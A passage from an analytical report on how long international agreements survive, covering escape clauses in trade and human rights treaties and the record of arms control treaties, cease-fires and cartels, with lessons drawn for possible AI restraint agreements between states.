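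The bias could also work in the opposite direction. If states insist on strict exit rules where the temptation to defect is greatest, strict rules would look less effective than they are. Koremenos's data, like the other datasets, leave out cooperation that never reached a treaty, and she illustrates this gap with the United States and Cuba.

A clause can help forecast how long an agreement will last even if its causal effect is unknown. If the leading AI powers agreed to a limit but insisted on a two-year term and withdrawal on three months' notice, a forecaster should probably expect it to end earlier than a similar agreement with no end date, because those terms would suggest that the parties had doubts. But persuading the same governments to accept a 20-year term might not make the limit last much longer.

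## How escape clauses affect survival

An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation for a time without withdrawing from the agreement, which helps when the state runs into trouble it couldn't foresee. A state that already objects to part of a treaty can instead make a reservation when it joins, which exempts it from that part.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) argues that escape clauses make agreements last longer. Researchers have since tested several parts of the theory, but rarely the claim about survival.

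### Safeguards and derogations

The standard example of an escape clause in trade is the safeguard. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over, a government may raise barriers when imports cause "serious injury" to one of its industries. In the United States, a trade commission investigates first, and the president may then grant protection for up to five years, which can be extended by three. American industries and officials started 92 such cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries received protection.

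*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 2005) discusses a WTO rule that limits repeated use of safeguards. After a safeguard ends, the government must wait as long as the safeguard lasted before imposing it again.

The standard example from human rights is the derogation. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights may suspend some rights, such as freedom of assembly, as far as the crisis strictly requires. It may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. It must also tell the UN Secretary-General which rights it is suspending, why, and when the suspension will end.

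A safeguard hurts foreign exporters, so their governments have a reason to demand something in return. Governments seldom challenge another country's derogation, which mostly affects that country's own people.

### Comply, escape or defect

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Each would gain by protecting its own industry while the other stays open, but both do better with low barriers than with high ones. They face the same choice in every period, and either can punish a breach by raising its own barriers permanently.

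Domestic pressure for protection rises and falls at random. Each government knows how strong the pressure at home is now, but not how strong it will be later or what the other government is facing. Let B be what a government gains by breaking the rules for one period. B grows with the pressure. Without an escape clause, the agreement survives every shock only if

max B < δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N)

Here P is the average payoff per period when both governments comply, and N is the payoff when neither does. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values the next period relative to the present one. The right-hand side is the value today of the future cooperation that a breach would destroy. If δ is 0.9 and P exceeds N by 4, that value is 36. A surge of pressure that raised B to 50 would end the agreement, even if both governments wanted to keep it in every other year.

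An escape clause gives the government a third option, which is to raise its barriers, accept a penalty k, and go back to complying in the next period. The other side tolerates this because it may one day need the clause too.

A government gets the same benefit, B, whether it uses the escape clause or defects. However large the shock, defecting spares it only the penalty for escaping, k, and it loses the agreement's future benefits. There is therefore a highest penalty, K, that a government would accept to stay in the agreement. It complies when B is below both k and K, escapes when B is at least k and k is no more than K, and defects when both B and k are above K.

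This table uses invented numbers, with K fixed at 36:

| Penalty | Ordinary year (B = 5) | Shock year (B = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Escape | Escape |
| 20 | Comply | Escape |
| 40 | Comply | Defect |

A penalty of 3 is too low to deter routine use. At 40, escaping costs more than the agreement is worth, so the first big shock ends it. Only the penalty of 20 keeps the rules working in ordinary years and the agreement alive in bad ones. (In the full model K isn't fixed, because it depends on how often the governments expect to escape. If both escaped every year, the agreement would be worth far less than 36 to either of them.)

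A government pays the penalty because it wants the agreement to continue, so no outside body has to force it to. The organization only has to check the payment and tell the other members. Even governments that care little about the future can cooperate under such a clause, but K is lower for them, so the penalty must also be lower and they will use the clause more often.

The governments negotiate the penalty before the agreement begins. Two identical governments would choose the same penalty. In reality, a government that can resist its industries will want a higher penalty than one that can't. Rosendorff and Milner leave the harder negotiation between such governments to future research.

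They also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to conclude, because states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time, and an escape clause makes the terms less final. They think using an escape clause is usually easier than renegotiating the whole agreement, which states are more likely to do when it has a fixed term. But the escape clause can become the main dispute. In July 2008, WTO members trying to complete a new trade deal argued over how far developing countries could protect farmers from import surges, and the talks collapsed.

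The model's most important assumption for survival is that shocks are temporary. High pressure for protection in one year does not help predict pressure in the next. But an industry in long-term decline would press for protection every year, and its government might never return to full compliance.

### From shocks to survival

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious shock occurs in 5% of years and that every shock ends the treaty. About 21% of treaties would then last 30 years. If an escape clause lets a treaty survive four out of five shocks, the chance that it ends falls to 1% a year, and about 74% of treaties would last 30 years.

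The 74% is the chance that a treaty is still legally in force at year 30, even if it is suspended. If each escape lasts five years, a treaty that survives to year 30 has roughly a 19% chance of being suspended at the time, so the chance that it is both in force and fully observed is about 60%. If escapes never ended, that chance would fall back to 21%, because only treaties that had never met a shock would still be fully observed. An escape clause can therefore more than triple the chance that a treaty is legally in force at year 30 without raising the chance that it is fully observed.

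### Does the cost of escape matter?

The trade record supports the prediction that governments use escape clauses more when the penalty for using them is smaller. Under the old GATT rules, a government that imposed a safeguard under Article XIX had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Governments invoked the article only 150 times between 1950 and 1994.

Governments had less demanding alternatives to the official escape clause. Anti-dumping duties, tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, require no compensation. In 2001, Rosendorff and Milner counted more than two thousand uses of them since 1970. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their own sales, and many exporters agreed because scarcity raised their prices. The model has no equivalent of these arrangements. Their use suggests that when the conditions for using an escape clause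 are too demanding, governments may get around the rules instead of leaving the agreement.

Trade negotiators tried to correct this in the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. They banned the export restraints and removed the right to retaliate during a safeguard's first three years. These changes gave governments more reason to use safeguards, but they still preferred anti-dumping duties, a pattern Bown (2002) tried to explain in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* Between 1995 and 2006, governments opened more than 2,900 anti-dumping investigations, about nine times as many as for safeguards and anti-subsidy duties combined. Making one escape clause easier to use apparently does little when governments have another that is easier still.

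Bown and Crowley (2013) used American data to test a related theory, in which a trade agreement holds together only if governments can raise tariffs after unexpected surges in imports. The data confirmed several of the theory's predictions about when the United States would impose anti-dumping duties and safeguards. This is evidence about when governments use these exceptions, but it doesn't show that the agreement would have collapsed without them.

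The history of exchange-rate agreements comes closer to testing whether escape clauses help agreements survive. Under the Bretton Woods system, countries kept their currencies at fixed rates but could devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase so vague that they did it often. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism also allowed changes, but its members grew less willing to accept them as they moved towards a single currency. Britain and Italy left in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner interpret these departures as a sign that the system had become too rigid. This fits their model well, but it is only one episode, and the mechanism survived the two departures.

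### Joining and depth

*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) examines whether the option to escape persuades states to promise more. It compares countries with and without a domestic anti-dumping law, since a government can't easily use the anti-dumping escape without one. The comparison covers whether countries joined the WTO, the maximum tariffs they promised, and the tariffs they actually charged.

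Anti-dumping laws affect whether countries join the WTO, but joining also makes countries more likely to adopt these laws, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore modelled both decisions. After this correction, countries with anti-dumping laws were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits and charged lower tariffs.

The first of these three outcomes measures joining, and the second measures depth. The third is closest to measuring compliance, although a country can charge less than its limit for reasons unrelated to the agreement. None of the three measures how long a commitment lasted.

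Baccini, Dür and Elsig found a similar pattern in preferential trade agreements, which cover only some countries. Deeper agreements contained more provisions for temporary escape. They also tended to restrict how members could use those provisions, which is consistent with the model because easy escape would do more damage to a deep agreement. This finding, too, is about how agreements are designed rather than how long they last.

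Even studies that followed agreements or organizations to their end contain little evidence about escape clauses. Debre and Dijkstra's flexibility score for international organizations, for example, didn't cover temporary suspension. Any future comparison will also face the selection problem, because states choose escape clauses to suit the trouble they expect.

### Derogations in emergencies

In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss found 586 derogations by 33 states from the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. Peru filed 264 of them, partly because its constitution limits a state of emergency to 60 days, so the government has to declare it again to extend it.

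Between 1977 and 2007, states belonged to at least one of the treaties for a total of 3,555 country-years. In 1,193 of those country-years the state had an emergency and could have used the escape clause, but states derogated in only about 20% of them.

Stable democracies had about twice the odds of derogating as other states, and so did countries whose courts could rule on the government's actions. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think these governments derogate to reassure voters and judges at home that the restrictions are lawful and will end. A government that announces a twelve-month ban on demonstrations in one region gains some patience from them, but its critics can then hold it to that period and region.

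Governments without strong courts or competitive elections mostly didn't use the escape clause. They could violate the treaty with few consequences, so they had no reason to accept even the small burden of giving public notice. In the terms of the trade model, an escape clause can work only if defection has serious consequences for the defector. Parties to a weakly monitored agreement may therefore cheat in secret instead of using its escape clause.

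These results measure how often states escape and for how long, so compliance needs a separate test. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer 2013) tests it using the rights that the Covenant never allows a state to suspend. A government that violates those rights more often during a notified emergency is going beyond what the clause permits. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite Neumayer's research as showing that autocracies increase violations of most Covenant rights during emergencies, so derogating evidently doesn't keep such governments within the permitted limits.

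### When escapes become permanent or spread

The main objection to escape clauses is that members may come to use them routinely. Pelc (2009), whom Hafner-Burton and colleagues quote on trade treaties, warns that a very flexible agreement can withstand shocks but invites so much abuse that it becomes irrelevant. Rosendorff reaches a milder conclusion with a later model in *Transparency and Flexibility*, where more flexibility makes an agreement more stable but full compliance less common.

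Some escapes last for years. When Hafner-Burton and colleagues wrote, Israel's derogation from the Covenant had been in place since 1991. Britain derogated over Northern Ireland from 1976 to 1984 and again from 1988 to 2001. States that had derogated recently were more likely to do so again. Among stable democracies and countries with strong courts, though, long derogations mostly accompanied severe political violence, and some governments narrowed them as conditions improved. Turkey suspended several rights in ten provinces in 1990, lifted the restrictions in some of them the next year, and by 1992 had restored all but one of the rights in the rest.

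The evidence on whether states copy each other's derogations is mixed. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that states were no more likely to derogate when others in their region had done so. The pandemic may have been different. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during COVID-19, counts 18 by Guatemala and 17 by Peru, and finds that the countries involved don't fit the earlier pattern of mostly stable democracies. But many governments faced the same emergency at once, so these derogations needn't mean that they were copying each other.

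The United States, Canada, the European Union and Australia were once the main users of anti-dumping measures, but Zanardi (2016) describes them as a form of protection that many countries now use regularly. Countries that cut their tariff limits more deeply were also slightly more likely to open anti-dumping investigations afterwards, so governments took back a little of what they had conceded. Even so, most of the tariff limits remain intact. Bown and Crowley report that anti-dumping duties and safeguards covered only 4–6% of the products that the United States imported in the years they studied.

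The national security exception is harder to contain. It lets a government take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, without having to offer compensation or prove that an industry has suffered. In 2018 the United States relied on it to defend tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, including on imports from allies. The European Union and others retaliated, arguing that the tariffs were really safeguards and in effect trying to impose the higher penalty that safeguards carry. WTO panels rejected the American defence in 2022, but the United States kept the tariffs and denied that the WTO could review its security decisions. In 2025 it raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

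Defenders of escape clauses reply that the alternative was open breach. The steel case partly supports them, because a government that keeps its tariffs after losing the legal argument would probably have imposed them without the exception. The United States also remained a WTO member. But the limits on its steel and aluminium tariffs no longer restrained it, and other governments can now make the same security argument. The WTO's *World trade report 2009* (2009) says that too much flexibility may undermine the value of commitments, while too little may make the rules unsustainable.

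Most arms control agreements have lacked escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner found no provision for temporary suspension in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles or most of the agreements from the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Some of these treaties allowed withdrawal after notice, and some had a fixed term. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands to break arms limits than trade rules, since the public is less involved and the military often helps negotiate the terms. Another likely reason is that a country can lower a tariff again after a bad year, but its rivals can't easily undo what it learned or built while an arms limit was suspended. The same may be true of limits on AI.

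## How long agreements to limit arms and rivalry have lasted

Arms limits are probably the closest precedent for AI restraint agreements, because rivals accept them even though each could gain by cheating. No dataset covers their lifetimes as thoroughly as existing datasets cover those of alliances and international organizations, and Kuhn (2022) notes that researchers know little about what makes arms control institutions resilient. But there are few enough major agreements to examine each one.

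### Nineteen agreements

The agreements below all took effect, limited military forces or opened them to observation, and included at least two of the five states that are now permanent members of the UN Security Council. The list favours the best-known agreements and omits others that qualify, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against using chemical weapons, so any rate calculated from it is rough. Including only agreements that took effect also excludes some failures, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force.

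| Agreement | In force | Parties | Term | Verification | Ending, or status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush–Bagot (warships on the Great Lakes) | 1817– | US, Britain (now Canada) | Unlimited, six months' notice | None | In force |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | To end of 1936, then two years' notice | No inspections | Ended by Japan's notice |
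| London Naval Treaty | 1930–1936 | Same five, two of them only in part | To end of 1936 | No inspections | Main limits expired |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961– | 12 at first, now over 50 | Unlimited | Mutual inspection | In force |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963– | Over 120 | Unlimited | Each state's own monitoring | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967– | Over 110 | Unlimited | Very little | In force |
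| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970– | About 190 | 25 years, then unlimited | International inspections | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | US, Soviet Union | 5 years | Satellites | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | US, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Unlimited | Satellites | US withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | Over 180 | Unlimited | None | In force |
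| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | US, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Unlimited | Inspections until 2001 | US withdrawal |
| Conventional Forces in Europe | 1992– | 30 | Unlimited | Inspections | Russia left in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| START I | 1994–2009 | US, Russia, three other ex-Soviet states | 15 years | Inspections | Expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | 193 | Unlimited | Inspections | In force |
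| Ottawa landmine convention | 1999– | 162 | Unlimited | Self-reporting | In force; five exits in 2025–26 |
| Open Skies | 2002– | 26 at first, later 34, now 32 | Unlimited | Observation flights | In force without the US and Russia |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | US, Russia | To end of 2012 | None of its own | Replaced by New START |
| New START | 2011–2026 | US, Russia | 10 years, extended by 5 | Inspections until 2020 | Expired |
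| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–2025 | Iran and six powers | Limits of different lengths | International inspections | US exit in 2018, Iranian breaches from 2019, UN sanctions restored in 2025 |

Nine of the 19 agreements have ended, and eight are still in force with most of their members. Of the other two, one has lost Russia and the other has lost both Russia and the United States. Of the nine that ended, four expired on schedule, two ended when the United States withdrew, one ended after Japan gave notice, one was replaced by a successor, and the Iran deal collapsed over several years.

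### Limits on weapons in use compared with broad bans

Ten of these agreements limited weapons that the parties already had. Only Rush–Bagot still works. If Russia's exit counts as the end of the treaty on conventional forces, the other nine all ended, after a combined 154 years in force. They ended at a rate of about 5.8% a year, close to the rough estimate for alliances. If that rate stayed constant, 17% of such agreements would last at least 30 years.

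Adding one agreement, Rush–Bagot, which has lasted 209 years, lowers the rate to 2.5% and nearly triples the 30-year figure, to 48%. Britain and the United States made it after the War of 1812, and it allowed each only a few small armed vessels on the lakes. The United States gave notice of termination in 1864, during its civil war, but cancelled the notice the next year. The two neighbours later stopped preparing to fight each other, so forecasters should probably give this case little weight when considering limits between active rivals.

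The six agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer parallel. They lasted 17 years on average, and all six have ended, so agreements still in force don't distort that figure. The two with unlimited terms lasted about 30 years each, and the four with fixed terms lasted between 5 and 15. But several of the shorter ones led to further agreements. Counted as a single effort, nuclear arms control between the two countries lasted from 1972 to 2026, though no treaty in force capped their long-range offensive weapons between 1977 and 1994.

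Seven of the 19 agreements are broad bans on a type of weapon or on military uses of a place: the Antarctic, test ban, outer space, non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmine treaties. None has ended in about 350 combined years, but their chance of ending could still be as high as 0.9% a year. That is the upper limit of the 95% confidence range, which a common rule puts at about 3/n when no event has occurred in n years of observation. Even at that rate, about 77% would last 30 years.

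The two groups differ partly because one party's exit ends a bilateral treaty but usually not a multilateral one. Only three of the seven multilateral bans have never had a party leave or seriously violate them. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union violated the biological convention, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical convention, and five states have left the landmine convention. The other three restrict activity in Antarctica, activity in space, and nuclear tests above ground or under water. Few governments had urgent plans to put bases in Antarctica or nuclear weapons in orbit, and those that wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons could do so underground.

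The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging. The United States and Russia both had large stocks when they joined, and by 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, under international inspection. But many militaries had come to believe that chemical weapons had limited use, and governments are unlikely to believe that about advanced AI.

### The naval treaties

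After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a costly battleship race. The Washington treaty fixed the total tonnage of their capital ships, the largest warships, in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The London treaty of 1930 extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

Neither treaty provided for inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that the parties didn't need them for the largest ships, which took years to build, usually in the open. Spies and newspapers could report a new battleship long before it was ready. They might miss a small excess over the weight limit, but the British Admiralty expected to notice any large one.

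The Washington treaty's limits worked for more than a decade. The parties spent less on large warships, although they kept competing in other arms. But Japan's navy increasingly resented its lower ratio, and the end of 1936 was a convenient time to leave, because the treaty would continue after that date unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which under the treaty's terms ended the limits for all five parties. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the size of ships but not their total tonnage, and the Second World War soon made this weaker agreement irrelevant.

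Japan left lawfully and gave the other parties the full two years' notice, but it was free to prepare during that time. Its designers were working on a new class of battleship before the limits expired, and in November 1937 builders began the *Yamato*, which at more than 60,000 tons far exceeded the old limit of 35,000. If AI developers could do most of the work for a prohibited system during a notice period, the warning would be much less useful to the other parties.

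It is hard to say how much the fixed term mattered. A treaty with no end date would have given Japan no obvious time to leave, but a government that wanted naval equality that badly would probably have left anyway.

### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice, under a supreme-interests clause like the one in the ABM Treaty.

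Inspections were the hardest part of the negotiations. Satellites could watch missiles in fixed silos, but these missiles were small and rode on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders feared that this would reveal other military secrets, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own factories either. The final treaty included less sweeping inspections. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

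These inspections ended after 13 years, in 2001, though the ban had no end date. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations, including installing launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire such missiles. After more than four years of argument, the United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and gave notice of withdrawal, and it left that August. The Trump administration also objected that the treaty didn't restrict China, which had built many missiles of this type. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

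The INF Treaty was legally in force for 31 years, but if the United States was right that Russia was violating it, it had stopped restraining Russia by 2014 at the latest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after opponents have stopped, which may prolong an agreement but can harm American security. Others argue that staying in preserves inspections and a chance to repair the agreement. That argument was weaker for the INF Treaty in 2014, because its inspections had already ended.

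An AI agreement should probably keep inspections going at least as long as its limits. Governments might be tempted to agree to end inspections sooner if they were the most contentious part of the deal.

### The end of the ABM Treaty and New START

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one, and admitted the breach in 1989. The treaty still remained in force until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted to build a national missile defence.

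Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that states negotiate arms limits for disarmament, for stability or to gain an advantage over a rival, and that the Nixon administration combined these purposes when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. An agreement with mixed purposes may be easier to sign because more officials have a reason to support it. But officials who supported it to gain an advantage lose that reason once the limit no longer provides one.

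Verification can break down while a treaty's limits continue to hold, as happened with New START. The treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it couldn't admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging the required data.

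The United States and Russia both said they continued to observe New START's numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Washington accused Russia of violating the inspection rules but never of exceeding the limits, as WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports. The treaty apparently restrained both sides for all 15 years it was in force, although they carried out inspections for only nine. American intelligence could still check many of the limits without inspections.

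New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump didn't take up the offer. He wanted a treaty that included China, which refused because it has only a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have 5,000 or more. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen that November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports no concrete agreement on arms control.

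When the SALT I interim agreement expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated a successor. The rise of a third power makes such an arrangement harder. An AI agreement between two leading countries could face the same difficulty if a third country caught up before the agreement was due for renewal.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

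The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and was among the first to join, but at about the same time it began to greatly expand its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

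In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention has no inspectors who could have settled the question. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Yeltsin acknowledged its existence in 1992.

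The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force throughout the secret Soviet weapons programme, so a survival analysis would count it as a success. But it hardly restrained the Soviet Union for almost two decades. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so it isn't clear how much the convention restrained the Americans either. It may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, and because the Soviet Union kept its programme secret, the public norm against biological weapons stayed intact.

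Governments later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but talks on a protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The United States objected partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets while still missing violators.

The biological case is especially worrying for AI because states could hide weapons work in ordinary laboratories and factories, and a secret training run might similarly look like legitimate computing. Without inspections, the parties to an AI agreement might wrongly believe for years that it was working.

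### The landmine withdrawals

The Ottawa convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. It took effect in 1999 and lost no members for more than 25 years. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left, citing the threat from Russia. Poland's exit took effect last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

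The five were only about 3% of the states that belonged, and 162 remain. But they border Russia, and Russia's neighbours are the most tempted to use mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Russia never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. A ban that a dangerous neighbour hasn't joined may hold only while relations with it are fairly good.

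Ukraine could not lawfully leave the Mine Ban Convention while it was at war with Russia. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention during the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that such suspensions are unlawful and that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines. The rule against wartime withdrawal therefore kept Ukraine legally bound but did not stop it from using mines. The rule may still have kept some pressure on Ukraine, which remains a party and claims only to have suspended its obligations.

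### Why arms control is rare

Arms races cost both sides money that they could save by agreeing to limits, yet such agreements are uncommon. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspections reveal other things besides cheating. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but inspections could reveal it.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. A deal deters cheating only if

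δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. If the attempt doesn't succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and δ is the discount factor, as in the trade model. The left-hand side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

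If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 1, k is 0.1 and G is 5, the chance of detection has to be at least 86% per period. If G falls to 4, 61% is enough. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban, since a few hidden weapons matter much less to a state that already has 100.

The inspected state also has to be safe from attack by the inspector. Suppose that any access that gives more than a 70% chance of detecting violations would also reveal where to strike, so that the inspecting state would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The parties could then agree if they needed a 61% chance of detection but not if they needed 86%, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. If satellites and spies already provide enough detection, the parties can avoid this problem.

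Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons programmes, which would have required inspecting his palaces and the security office that concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam himself, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because it feared they would show how weak those forces were.

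Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. Leaders may also refuse limits because they expect to win the race.

The theory also explains whether a working deal is possible better than it explains whether states sign a treaty. Coe and Vaynman define a deal as nobody arming, so the biological convention was never a deal with the Soviet Union, which signed it but kept arming. The trade-off can also worsen after signing. Russia accepted American inspectors under New START until 2020, but refused to readmit them once it saw the United States as an enemy in a war.

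The trade-off is less severe when the relevant sites contain few other secrets, when sensors improve, or when both sides trust a third party to inspect. It is worse when the prohibited activity is small, fast or similar to civilian work. An article in War on the Rocks applies this trade-off to AI and adds that rivals may have less reason to show restraint than nuclear powers that accept mutual vulnerability, if winning the AI race could bring a lasting monopoly.

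Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by New Books Network (2026). But changes in domestic institutions also made alliances more likely to end early, so the political conditions that allow an agreement may not last long after the parties sign it.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change behaviour?

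Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five recognized nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology, and the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* records that Argentina dismissed the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed". Almost every state still joined, and only North Korea left in the treaty's first 50 years.

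This record doesn't prove that the treaty restrained anyone. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by joining, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built them. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by accounting for how likely each state was to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting their spread.

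*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests two ways the treaty could limit proliferation. Inspections and regular reporting make it harder to cheat unnoticed, and membership strengthens domestic opponents of a weapons programme.

Other researchers are less sure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies with different results, and whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect. Few states have ever sought nuclear weapons, and those that joined the treaty often differed from the rest in ways that are hard to measure, such as how safe they felt. American security guarantees probably also persuaded some allies to do without their own nuclear weapons.

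The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at the review conferences of 2015 and 2022, but this did not affect the treaty's legal force, and they scheduled the next conference for April and May 2026. Iraq and Libya both ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were parties to the treaty, but neither obtained a weapon. For AI, the most useful precedent may be that an imperfect treaty can make cheating slower and riskier.

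### Cease-fires and cartels

Cease-fires and cartels deal with subjects further from AI restraint, but they involve the same problem of getting rivals to keep a promise. Cease-fires are especially useful to researchers because it is usually obvious when one has failed.

*Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna, 2003) compares the provisions of 48 cease-fires in wars between states after 1945, accounting for conditions that make peace easier or harder, such as whether one side had won decisively. Peace lasted longer when the agreement created a demilitarized zone, when an outside power explicitly guaranteed it, when peacekeepers were present, or when the two sides had a joint commission to settle disputes. The 1953 Korean armistice, for example, created a demilitarized zone four kilometres wide. The two Koreas still have no peace treaty, but full-scale war hasn't resumed in 73 years.

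These measures make a surprise attack harder and keep accidents from escalating. An AI agreement could copy the joint commission fairly easily, so that the parties could discuss an ambiguous training run before either retaliated. The equivalent of a demilitarized zone is less obvious, but it might be a limit that keeps permitted computing so far below a dangerous level that a party would need a long time to cross the gap. Fortna's sample is small, though, and parties may still have agreed to strong provisions partly because they wanted peace more.

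Cartels are groups of companies that agree to limit output or fix prices. They usually can't go to court when a member cheats, much as governments have no world authority to enforce a treaty. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow report an average lifetime of about five years across a range of studies, though many cartels collapse within a year and others last more than ten. Members do cheat, but Levenstein and Suslow conclude that new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when the market changes are bigger problems.

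Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), examines 81 international cartels, which lasted about eight years on average. It separates cartels that competition authorities broke up from those that ended through cheating, disagreement or new competitors. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales differed from their quotas were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to end without action by the authorities.

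Cartels with the most cheating also have the most occasion to retaliate, so retaliation may not be what destroys their agreements. The sample also includes only cartels that the authorities caught. But the finding on compensation is relevant to AI, since a limit would burden some countries more than others and those burdens would change as the technology developed. An agreement that already had a way to share them might not need renegotiating each time they changed.

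## What proposed AI restraint agreements say about duration and withdrawal

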